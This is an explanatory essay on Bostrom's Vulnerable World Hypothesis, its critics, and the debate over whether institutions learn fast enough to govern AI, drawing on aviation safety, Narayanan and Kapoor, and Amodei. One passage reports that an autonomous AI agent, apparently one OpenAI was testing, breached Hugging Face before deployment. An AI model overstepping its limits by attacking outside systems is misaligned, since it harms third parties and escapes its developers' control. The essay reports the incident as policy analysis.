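Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The precise version is a conditional. If people go on developing technology, they will at some point gain abilities that make devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

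- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests pull the other way.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely for money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

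Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. World output fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

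Ord was concerned with catastrophes that humanity could never recover from. Bostrom includes lesser catastrophes because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic controls, and many people would accept those controls to prevent something well short of extinction. Survivors of such an event could try again, as survivors of a great war could, but the dangerous knowledge would still be available.

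Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Who does the damage

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who causes the devastation and why. In what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that a handful of malicious people can bring it about. His example is easy nukes. Threats of punishment don't deter people who don't mind dying, so police have to stop them before they act.

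In Type-2a, powerful actors have an incentive to do something catastrophic. During the Cold War, both superpowers came to have missile submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, which made striking first unattractive. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have survived almost unscathed, and each government would have had reason to fear that the other was about to strike. Domestic surveillance does little to reduce this danger, because the danger comes from the governments themselves. Surveillance might even make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens. Reducing the danger requires agreements that states cannot safely break.

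In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. Bostrom's example is a world where carbon dioxide heats the planet several times more than it really does, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C. Again, states mainly need to agree with each other. Ordinary policing would be enough within each state, because emissions take years to build up, a government can fine polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape.

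Type-0 covers bad luck. A physics experiment that everyone thought safe might turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter called "strange matter". Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Police and treaties don't directly help with a mistake that everybody shares. More checking might help, provided that less careful people don't go ahead in the meantime.

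Some dangers would need both policing within countries and agreement between them. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that refused to watch its citizens closely would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country refused out of respect for its citizens' privacy.

### One person in a million

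The danger from small groups depends heavily on how many people have access to the weapon. Suppose each person with access independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The chance that nobody uses it that year is 0.999999 raised to the power of the number of people with access, and the chance of at least one use is one minus that. If police stop 99% of attempts, each person's annual chance of a successful use falls to one in a hundred million.

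| People with access | Yearly chance of at least one use | The same if police stop 99% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 100 million | practically certain | 63% |

Stopping 99% of attempts has the same effect as cutting the number of people with access by 99%. This greatly reduces the risk in any one year, but the risk accumulates. With a million people and 99% of attempts stopped, the chance of at least one use in a century is still 63%. If all eight billion people had access, there would be about 8,000 attempts a year, and 80 would succeed. To bring the yearly chance of a success down to 1%, police would have to stop all but about one attempt in 800,000. This is why Bostrom asks for policing that makes such acts "virtually impossible", a standard that no police force has ever met for any crime.

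The rate is an assumption. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, but not all of them would act in a given year. People with access are also not a random sample, since laboratories can screen their staff. It is also doubtful that people would act independently, because a first attack would give others the idea.

A single attack might not devastate civilization. If each attack killed a million people, it would take about 1,200 attacks to kill 15% of humanity. If ten million people were able to attack and there were no policing, there would be ten attacks a year, and reaching that toll would take more than a century, though the economy might collapse long before. If everyone were able to attack, it would take less than two months. A pathogen that could kill billions would need to be released only once, so the percentages in the table would be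 close to the chance of devastation itself. Bostrom therefore thinks civilization might get by if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, but would probably last only a few years if the same effort produced such a pathogen. Both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

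### What Bostrom would do about it

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. People could restrict technology, change human motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern the world far more effectively.

He rejects a general halt to invention because he thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it worked. Instead, he favours holding back particular technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, a policy he calls differential technological development. For instance, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. This policy gives society more time, but it fails if no adequate protection is ever possible.

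Changing motives would help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to use such weapons to cause mass devastation, would reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of willing users needed for devastation could be anything from one to more than a thousand. Halving their number prevents devastation only if there were enough of them before and too few afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, halving is a change of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, it changes the outcome in 5 to 10% of cases. This is a serious problem for Persson and Savulescu's moral bioenhancement, which would have to work on nearly everyone to reduce this danger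 much. Better motives could do more in a handful of rival governments, where changing a few minds might be enough.

That leaves policing and governance. To show what extreme policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. If software detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs watch the officers for abuse. The Orwellian names are deliberate. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

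Imprisoning innocent people would be a greater harm of global control than its financial cost. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were a plotter, that ratio would mean about 8,000 plotters and 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within it, a system could wrongly pick out no more than one innocent person in 10,000. A system that was wrong about 1% of innocent people would pick out 80 million.

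He uses "global governance" to mean an ability to settle the gravest disputes between states, even when some states have strong reasons to cheat. In the first-strike example, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, or it could keep an arsenal of its own in case a state rebuilt one. The authority could be a multilateral institution or, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

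Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends all this. In the discussion under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters objected that he only analyses surveillance and does not advocate it. The essayist pointed to the summary of Bostrom's paper, which says that a general ability to cope with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Both descriptions are fair, because Bostrom says what general protection would take and counts that as a reason in favour, but does not judge whether the reason is strong enough once the costs are included.

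Bostrom doubts that waiting to build the controls until a black ball came into view would work. The superpowers lived with an obvious threat of nuclear war for decades, spent more than ten trillion dollars on the weapons, and agreed on only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, and the warning might last only days if, for example, a blogger explained how to turn a laboratory's published result into a weapon. He suggests that states might build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

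### Doubts about the hypothesis

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He cites Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Hanson also quotes, went further and claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago.

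Kelly's claim is too strong, since in 2015 a co-pilot killed 149 other people by flying an airliner into a mountain. But an arsonist with flammable liquid had killed more than that on an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, in 2003. Hanson's doubt is a good answer to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable each year. It is weaker against the hypothesis itself, which concerns some future level of technology and doesn't predict a steady rise before then. The power of states to destroy cities jumped in 1945, and few people who had studied the trend in explosives up to 1944 would have foreseen it. The lack of a rise so far does make it less likely that the next invention will be the black ball. Neither side of this exchange settles whether AI is already changing the risk from biological weapons, which has to be studied by testing actual models.

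The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Nielsen notes that it covers all possible future technologies, which nobody can survey, and that an invention can be more or less destructive depending on what else exists at the time. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. He proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even in a semi-anarchic world. He thinks most people who work on technology take the friendly view for granted.

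*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that advanced vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered pandemic, so surveillance is necessary only if the definition of a black ball assumes that it is. One commenter points out that the definition does assume something close to this, since a black ball is a technology that devastates civilization by default, and one that masks can defeat doesn't qualify. This makes the argument consistent but leaves open whether any real technology will meet the definition, which can't be settled by a thought experiment. Another commenter objects that discovering a protective technology is not the same as deploying it worldwide, and that the defence may have to work everywhere and all the time because an attacker may need to succeed only once. The essay's author replies that the outcome depends on cost, and that a virus that costs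 attackers five dollars per infection might need a vaccine at a dollar a dose. But even a cheap vaccine takes time to make and deliver, so against a fast-spreading disease the speed of production matters as much as the price.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković disputes the comparison of invention to drawing blindly from an urn. He argues that engineers build each technology on neighbouring ones, in steps they can explain, so researchers could map the possible technologies in advance, find the dangerous ones and not develop them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to its owner but is routine for a mechanic with a good mental map of the parts. He argues that controlling the direction of research makes more sense than waiting for dangerous inventions and then putting everyone under surveillance.

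Bostrom partly accepts this. He says that the urn would be more realistic if the balls had textures that gave clues to their colour, and if strings tied some of them together. The objection also doesn't show that the urn holds no black ball, since a map might reveal several. Nielsen even argues that understanding matter could make a black ball easier to find, because a scientist who has that understanding can go straight to the dangerous arrangements, whereas natural processes try an enormous number of arrangements at random. A simple but catastrophic arrangement may therefore exist even if nature has not produced it by now.

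Ćirković mainly offers an alternative remedy, a map of the most dangerous inventions, which he presents as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. Szilard would have recognised its weakness. The map would greatly help anyone who wanted to build one of these inventions, but if the mapmakers kept it secret, they would have to ask other scientists to give up lines of research without saying why.

### Objections to the remedy

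Even if the urn holds a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, it doesn't follow that anyone should build a global surveillance system. Hanson complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which Bostrom considers well known. There may be drawbacks nobody has thought of, just as there may be unknown benefits. Hanson also borrows the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", since an extreme, unlikely story in favour of more control is hard to weigh against an equally extreme one in favour of less. Bostrom replies that he set out to add one neglected reason for stronger governance and left others to weigh it against the rest. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide.

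Nielsen doubts that the benefits of global control outweigh its drawbacks. He suspects that there are other solutions, though he does not yet know which is most promising. One of his ideas is to make safety profitable. Markets undersupply protection because everyone benefits from it whether they pay or not, so governments might tax companies for the harm their technologies do, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" somewhat like a carbon tax. Such a tax could steer large firms towards safer products, but it would have no effect on a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

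His other idea is to redesign surveillance so that it protects liberty, with very strong guarantees that those in charge can detect catastrophic plots and do little else. He is struck by how little harm Apple seems to have done with its data, although it knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen. That is limited reassurance, because Apple cannot arrest anyone. But he has a point that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so their record may not show the best that people could do. Bostrom suggests a similar system, which would work only with permission from several independent parties and would reveal only what an investigation needs.

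Ćirković adds that surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. He names this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. If heavy policing slides into totalitarian rule, it may radicalise more people, which would seem to justify even heavier policing. A novel is weak evidence, and there are real cases on both sides. Egyptian jailers tortured Ayman al-Zawahiri long before he led al-Qaeda, but Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a prosperous democracy. The effect may also be modest. If halving the apocalyptic residual lowers the risk by only 5 or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. By the same reasoning, Ćirković's own plan to shrink the residual through deradicalisation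 would lower the risk only slightly.

### Tyranny without an end

A graver objection is that a world state might become a tyranny that nobody could remove. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a volume that Bostrom and Ćirković edited a decade before Bostrom's paper. The chapter treats lasting totalitarian rule as a global catastrophe in itself. Previewing it on Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing one can say about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Soviet rulers killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao.

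80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises the argument that totalitarian regimes have ended through defeat by foreign armies or a change of leader, and a world state would have no foreign enemies. Its subjects and officials would also have no freer, richer country to compare it with, and such comparisons helped weaken belief in the Soviet system. That would leave only succession as a threat, and North Korea's ruling family has survived two successions despite having a much richer rival next door. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere else to go.

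Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admitted this was guesswork. He worried most that exaggerated fears of doom might become the excuse for uniting the world. *Singleton*, a forum essay more sympathetic to world government, accepts that such a government would reduce most large risks, from nuclear war to pandemics, but not the risk of a stable tyranny with mass surveillance, which the essay counts as an existential risk in its own right.

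A tyranny might not even be good at preventing catastrophes. According to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the volume that contains Caplan's chapter, totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. The Soviet reactors fit the first claim. A world tyranny might therefore catch terrorists efficiently but still blunder into a disaster like the imagined physics experiment, where safety depends on someone daring to report a flaw in the calculations.

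Bostrom concedes that a world government would have a single point of failure, and that a bad regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He gives three answers. Designers could build in safeguards, such as requiring several parties' permission. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in a panic. Even if the risk of tyranny did rise, the increase might be worth accepting for protection against weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make.

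The answer about timing is the most persuasive, because frightened governments do build bad systems quickly. The safeguards are less convincing for a world state than for an ordinary one. The parties whose permission the system requires stay independent only as long as the government lets them, and under a world government nobody outside could help them. A surveillance system left on standby has the same weakness, since a future ruler would only need to switch it on. Whether the risk is worth accepting depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, which Bostrom leaves open. Someone who thinks a black ball very unlikely would be risking permanent tyranny to avoid a smaller danger.

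Caplan's argument is strongest against a single world government or an all-powerful state, and weaker against treaties under which separate countries each police a dangerous technology and inspect one another, because rival states and places to flee to would remain. But Bostrom would require the policing in every country, so even a world of many states could become uniformly oppressive if the weapon were easy enough to make.

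In practice Bostrom would start with much narrower measures. Laboratories could run background checks on staff who handle dangerous organisms, and a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed their own synthesis machine. The access calculation supports this. Cutting the number of people with access from ten million to a thousand lowers the yearly chance of misuse from near certainty to 0.1%, while stopping 99% of attempts by the ten million lowers it only to about 10%. He warns that such measures cover only some black balls, and perhaps for only a few years, until amateurs can do the work without a laboratory. Still, they restrict liberty only slightly, and a government can drop them if they prove unnecessary, which may not be true of a world state.

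## The case that institutions learn as technologies spread

Many defenders of technological progress doubt that officials can tell in advance what needs watching, as Bostrom's plan to monitor laboratories and DNA machines assumes. They think no society has ever been ready for a powerful technology when it arrived, because people find out what a technology does by using it. In their view, institutions become competent by dealing with the trouble a technology causes, so a government that holds back until it is ready will never be ready.

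### Knowledge that comes only from use

The physicist David Deutsch gives a philosophical version of this view in *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He treats optimism as a way of explaining failure. He argues that when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time", since people can do anything the laws of physics allow once they know how. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids making that person healthy, so there is a cure to be found. By the same reasoning, if people govern a dangerous technology badly, they have not yet learned how to govern it.

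Deutsch argues against planning as if no one will ever think of new solutions. He illustrates this with a story about a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. Within that year, the king or the prisoner might die, the horse might talk, or the prisoner might think of a way out that he cannot yet imagine. Deutsch therefore considers the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding anything not known to be safe, a form of pessimism. He also rejects blind optimism, which the business news site Bizcommunity summarises as carrying on as if bad outcomes will not happen. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that the question of who should rule mattered less than making sure people could remove bad rulers and policies without violence. Of the five abilities that make up institutional maturity, this view relies most on correction and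 least on foresight.

There is good evidence that foresight is weak, and some of it comes from people who want strict rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that when Anthropic fixed a list of requirements for future models in its voluntary safety policy, the list was likely to miss some of the biggest risks while unimportant items took up 95% of the compliance work. He connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily.

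Deutsch's argument is weaker on timing. It shows that a solution exists, but not that people will find it before they need it. He is right that mathematicians may be likely to solve a problem even if it is hard, but Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, and that delay put nobody in danger. The prisoner has a year to find a solution, but people may not have such a period when a mistake allows no second try.

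### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that institutions will have enough time to adapt to AI. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. In their account, researchers first invent a method, companies then build products with it, people start using the products, and finally firms and laws change to suit them. Most benefits and harms arrive in the later stages, which are slow.

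Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, because they had to redesign their factories around production lines first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more delay where mistakes have serious consequences. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

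When Narayanan repeated the argument in a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk answered that a change on the scale of electricity still sounds fairly abnormal. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid AI progress, disagrees more fundamentally. Its rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of the essay's claims, starting with the claim that AI will spread slowly. Both sides can find examples. A hospital can spend years deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system while one of its doctors already uses a chatbot to help with diagnoses.

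When a technology spreads slowly, institutions have many places to intervene. A criminal might use AI to write emails that trick employees into giving up passwords. The model has no information about whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss the criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they favor screening orders for materials.

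They call this approach resilience, which means preparing so that shocks do less harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think nonproliferation will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need harsher and harsher controls. It would also leave everyone depending on a few models with the same flaws, a weakness like the one that let computer worms spread in the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Bostrom's calculation focused on how many people have access to a weapon and how many attempts succeed. Resilience can reduce both the number of successful attempts and the deaths from each one.

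Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. One such measure is promoting open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run and alter them. They accept this risk because they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. A government that considers it merely unlikely would have to weigh the risk against the benefits of these measures.

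### How flying became safe

Commercial aviation is the most encouraging example of institutions learning from a technology's use. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) compares passenger deaths worldwide with the number of passenger boardings.

| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
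| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Someone who flew every day could expect to survive for about 960 years at the first rate and about 37,500 years at the last. The risk fell by roughly 7% a year for half a century, faster than the 5% in the earlier example of a society that survives by steadily reducing its danger.

Much of this learning began with accidents. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months of each other. To simulate a long series of flights, British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal tore. They published their findings on metal fatigue, and manufacturers in other countries used them.

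Shared rules helped such findings spread. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must investigate any fatal crash of a foreign airliner on its territory. An annex that governments adopted in 1951 says the purpose of investigations is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. Airlines must also report serious incidents in which nobody died.

Pilots' own mistakes were harder to learn about, because pilots had good reason to keep quiet. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and NASA set up a confidential reporting system.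 Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences, and those who report an unintentional error can usually avoid a penalty.

Aviation also relies a good deal on prevention. Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, the manufacturer must show a regulator that it meets detailed standards. Regulators wrote many of these standards in response to earlier crashes, and testing against them has prevented similar accidents since.

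Aviation's safety record includes failures to act adequately on known risks. A new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated soon afterwards that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions in the previous three years or so when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around that airport, but nobody had acted on these warnings adequately.

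### Whether the lesson carries over

Airlines can learn from experience because they operate so many flights. If n trials pass without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb puts the chance of failure per trial below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Airlines worldwide complete about three million flights a month, so a month without a crash would put the risk per flight below one in a million. By the same rule, some eighty years without a nuclear war show only that the yearly risk is below about 4%. A policy that cut that risk from 2% to 1% would be well worth having, but nobody could detect the improvement from the record.

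The causes of a plane crash are usually clear, because investigators have flight recorders and wreckage. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why transport became safer while social media did not. After a crash the public knows whom to blame, but researchers still dispute what social media does to its users. Biological accidents can be hard to trace, and governments can hide them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not acknowledge a military cause until 1992.

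Aviation operators also shared the losses from crashes. Pilots die with their passengers, and an airline whose plane crashes loses the aircraft and probably customers. Narayanan and Kapoor see something similar in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then closed. But someone who releases a virus on purpose wants the harm, and a company whose product contributed to a global disaster would bear only a small part of the losses.

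Deliberate misuse also differs from a mechanical fault because people who intend harm can study safeguards and adapt to them. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015, a co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and flew the airliner into a mountain.

Many AI failures meet these conditions fairly well. Faulty medical tools, fraud and small-scale hacking happen often, harm limited numbers of people and usually leave records. An engineered pandemic might meet none of them. Leaders who started a nuclear war would probably share the loss, but institutions have no small nuclear wars to learn from. For such dangers, institutions need substitutes for experience, such as near misses, exercises and attempts to breach their own defences. They learn from these only if the people involved report the results honestly and someone with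 authority acts on the reports. The case of the helicopters near Washington shows that this does not always happen.

### Replies to the events of 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson considered whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* According to them, Thompson agrees that AI will change employment slowly, but thinks its dangers in hacking and biology justify stopping companies from releasing some products.

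Their reply concedes that attackers do not have to wait for slow diffusion. A hospital must train staff and change its routines before it benefits from AI, while a criminal can start at once. The case for safety therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. In hacking, Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can benefit more. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and they became mainly defensive tools because companies can examine their own systems more closely than outsiders can. But the transition was rough. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

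They think restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow close behind the best ones. They would use that time to strengthen defences. For example, trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in screening. They admit that the American government has an underwhelming record on resilience, which needs money from legislators and cooperation between agencies. So although they describe what a competent government could do, they give little reason to expect the American government to do it.

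Events in July supported part of their case. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, safety restrictions meant to hinder attackers blocked the work, so the company used GLM, a Chinese model. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had made limits on hacking abilities a condition of releasing the American models.

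The response to the breach somewhat resembled aviation's response to accidents, though it lacked an independent investigator with a legal duty to publish. Hugging Face described the breach publicly in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), replaced the stolen credentials, tightened access to its computers and changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day. More than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance to share open security tools, though Platformer sees it mostly as a lobbying effort for open-source models.

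The attack is a bigger problem for the claim that risks appear when people deploy AI. OpenAI concluded in an August 2026 technical report that agents it was testing had probably carried it out. The harm reached another company before any customer had adopted the agents, so the slow later stages offered no protection.

In September, after Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research its models now lead, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating research. At many companies AI already writes nearly all the code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and people still do the work between tasks that nobody can specify in advance. He thinks this bottleneck helps people stay in control, and he would regulate its removal through a closed loop in which AI systems improve AI systems without human involvement. This position gives control over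 development more weight than the 2025 essay did, which treated the speed of research as not directly relevant to AI's impact. It would also require regulators to act before harm occurs, which people who think institutions learn as technologies are used expect them to do badly.

### The pacing problem

Institutions that learn from a technology's use still have to learn faster than it changes. Legal scholar Gary Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) gives two reasons why they often do not. Lawmakers tend to write laws as if the things they regulate will stay much the same, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models before the law came into force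 in August 2024.

Even in aviation, a model of institutional learning, modernisation can be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine AI producing a century of technological progress in ten years while people think and negotiate at their usual speed. On that timetable, the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

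Amodei thinks policy is already too slow. He compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He fears that governments' first steps are at least a year behind.

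Amodei allows for learning from experience. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic knew too little about how the dangers would appear to recommend detailed rules, so it proposed only that companies disclose their tests and report serious incidents. Amodei says the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model have since made the danger plain. He now wants an authority like the FAA, with outside experts testing the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

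The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a rating and assignment system would help match them with evaluators. The rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds weaken the suspicion that a leading company wants rules to burden small rivals, although Amodei still has an interest in which rules Congress writes.

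The comparison with the FAA overstates how much AI evaluators know. An aircraft inspector knows how much load a wing must bear because engineers have broken many wings in tests. AI evaluators have only a few years of experience, with systems that change every few months, so an AI regulator founded now would start closer to where aviation was in the 1920s. This lack of experience is a reason to begin collecting incident reports early. Amodei expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter controls.

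### Using AI to speed up institutions

AI, the technology that outpaces institutions, might also help them keep up. Tessler and colleagues tested one way it could do so in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. Their experiments, run largely at Google DeepMind, involved 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to simulate a vote and showed the group the winning statement. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

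Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Discussion also increased agreement within groups by about 8 percentage points on the study's measure. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

This result is real but modest, because the human mediators were ordinary participants paid for the job, not professional diplomats. The people in the groups also had little reason to lie about what they wanted. Governments bargaining over weapons often have reason to lie, and if they misstate their positions, the system will find a compromise that doesn't reflect what they want. Such tools should help most in an assurance game and least when one side intends to cheat.

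In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue more broadly that people can influence which AI applications arrive first, even if they can do little about the overall pace. Funders could gather training data, pay for computing power and help officials adopt tools for forecasting, weighing evidence, negotiating and checking agreements. An AI inspector might, for example, examine a rival's secret laboratory and report only whether the rival was keeping a treaty, provided both sides could trust the machine. When AI abilities are growing quickly, getting such a tool even a few months sooner could matter a great deal. The proposal applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to institutions.

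Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, because much of the error left in those teams' forecasts is due to chance. If they are right, AI can make good forecasts cheaper and more widely available, but it cannot give governments the foresight that Deutsch thinks nobody can have.

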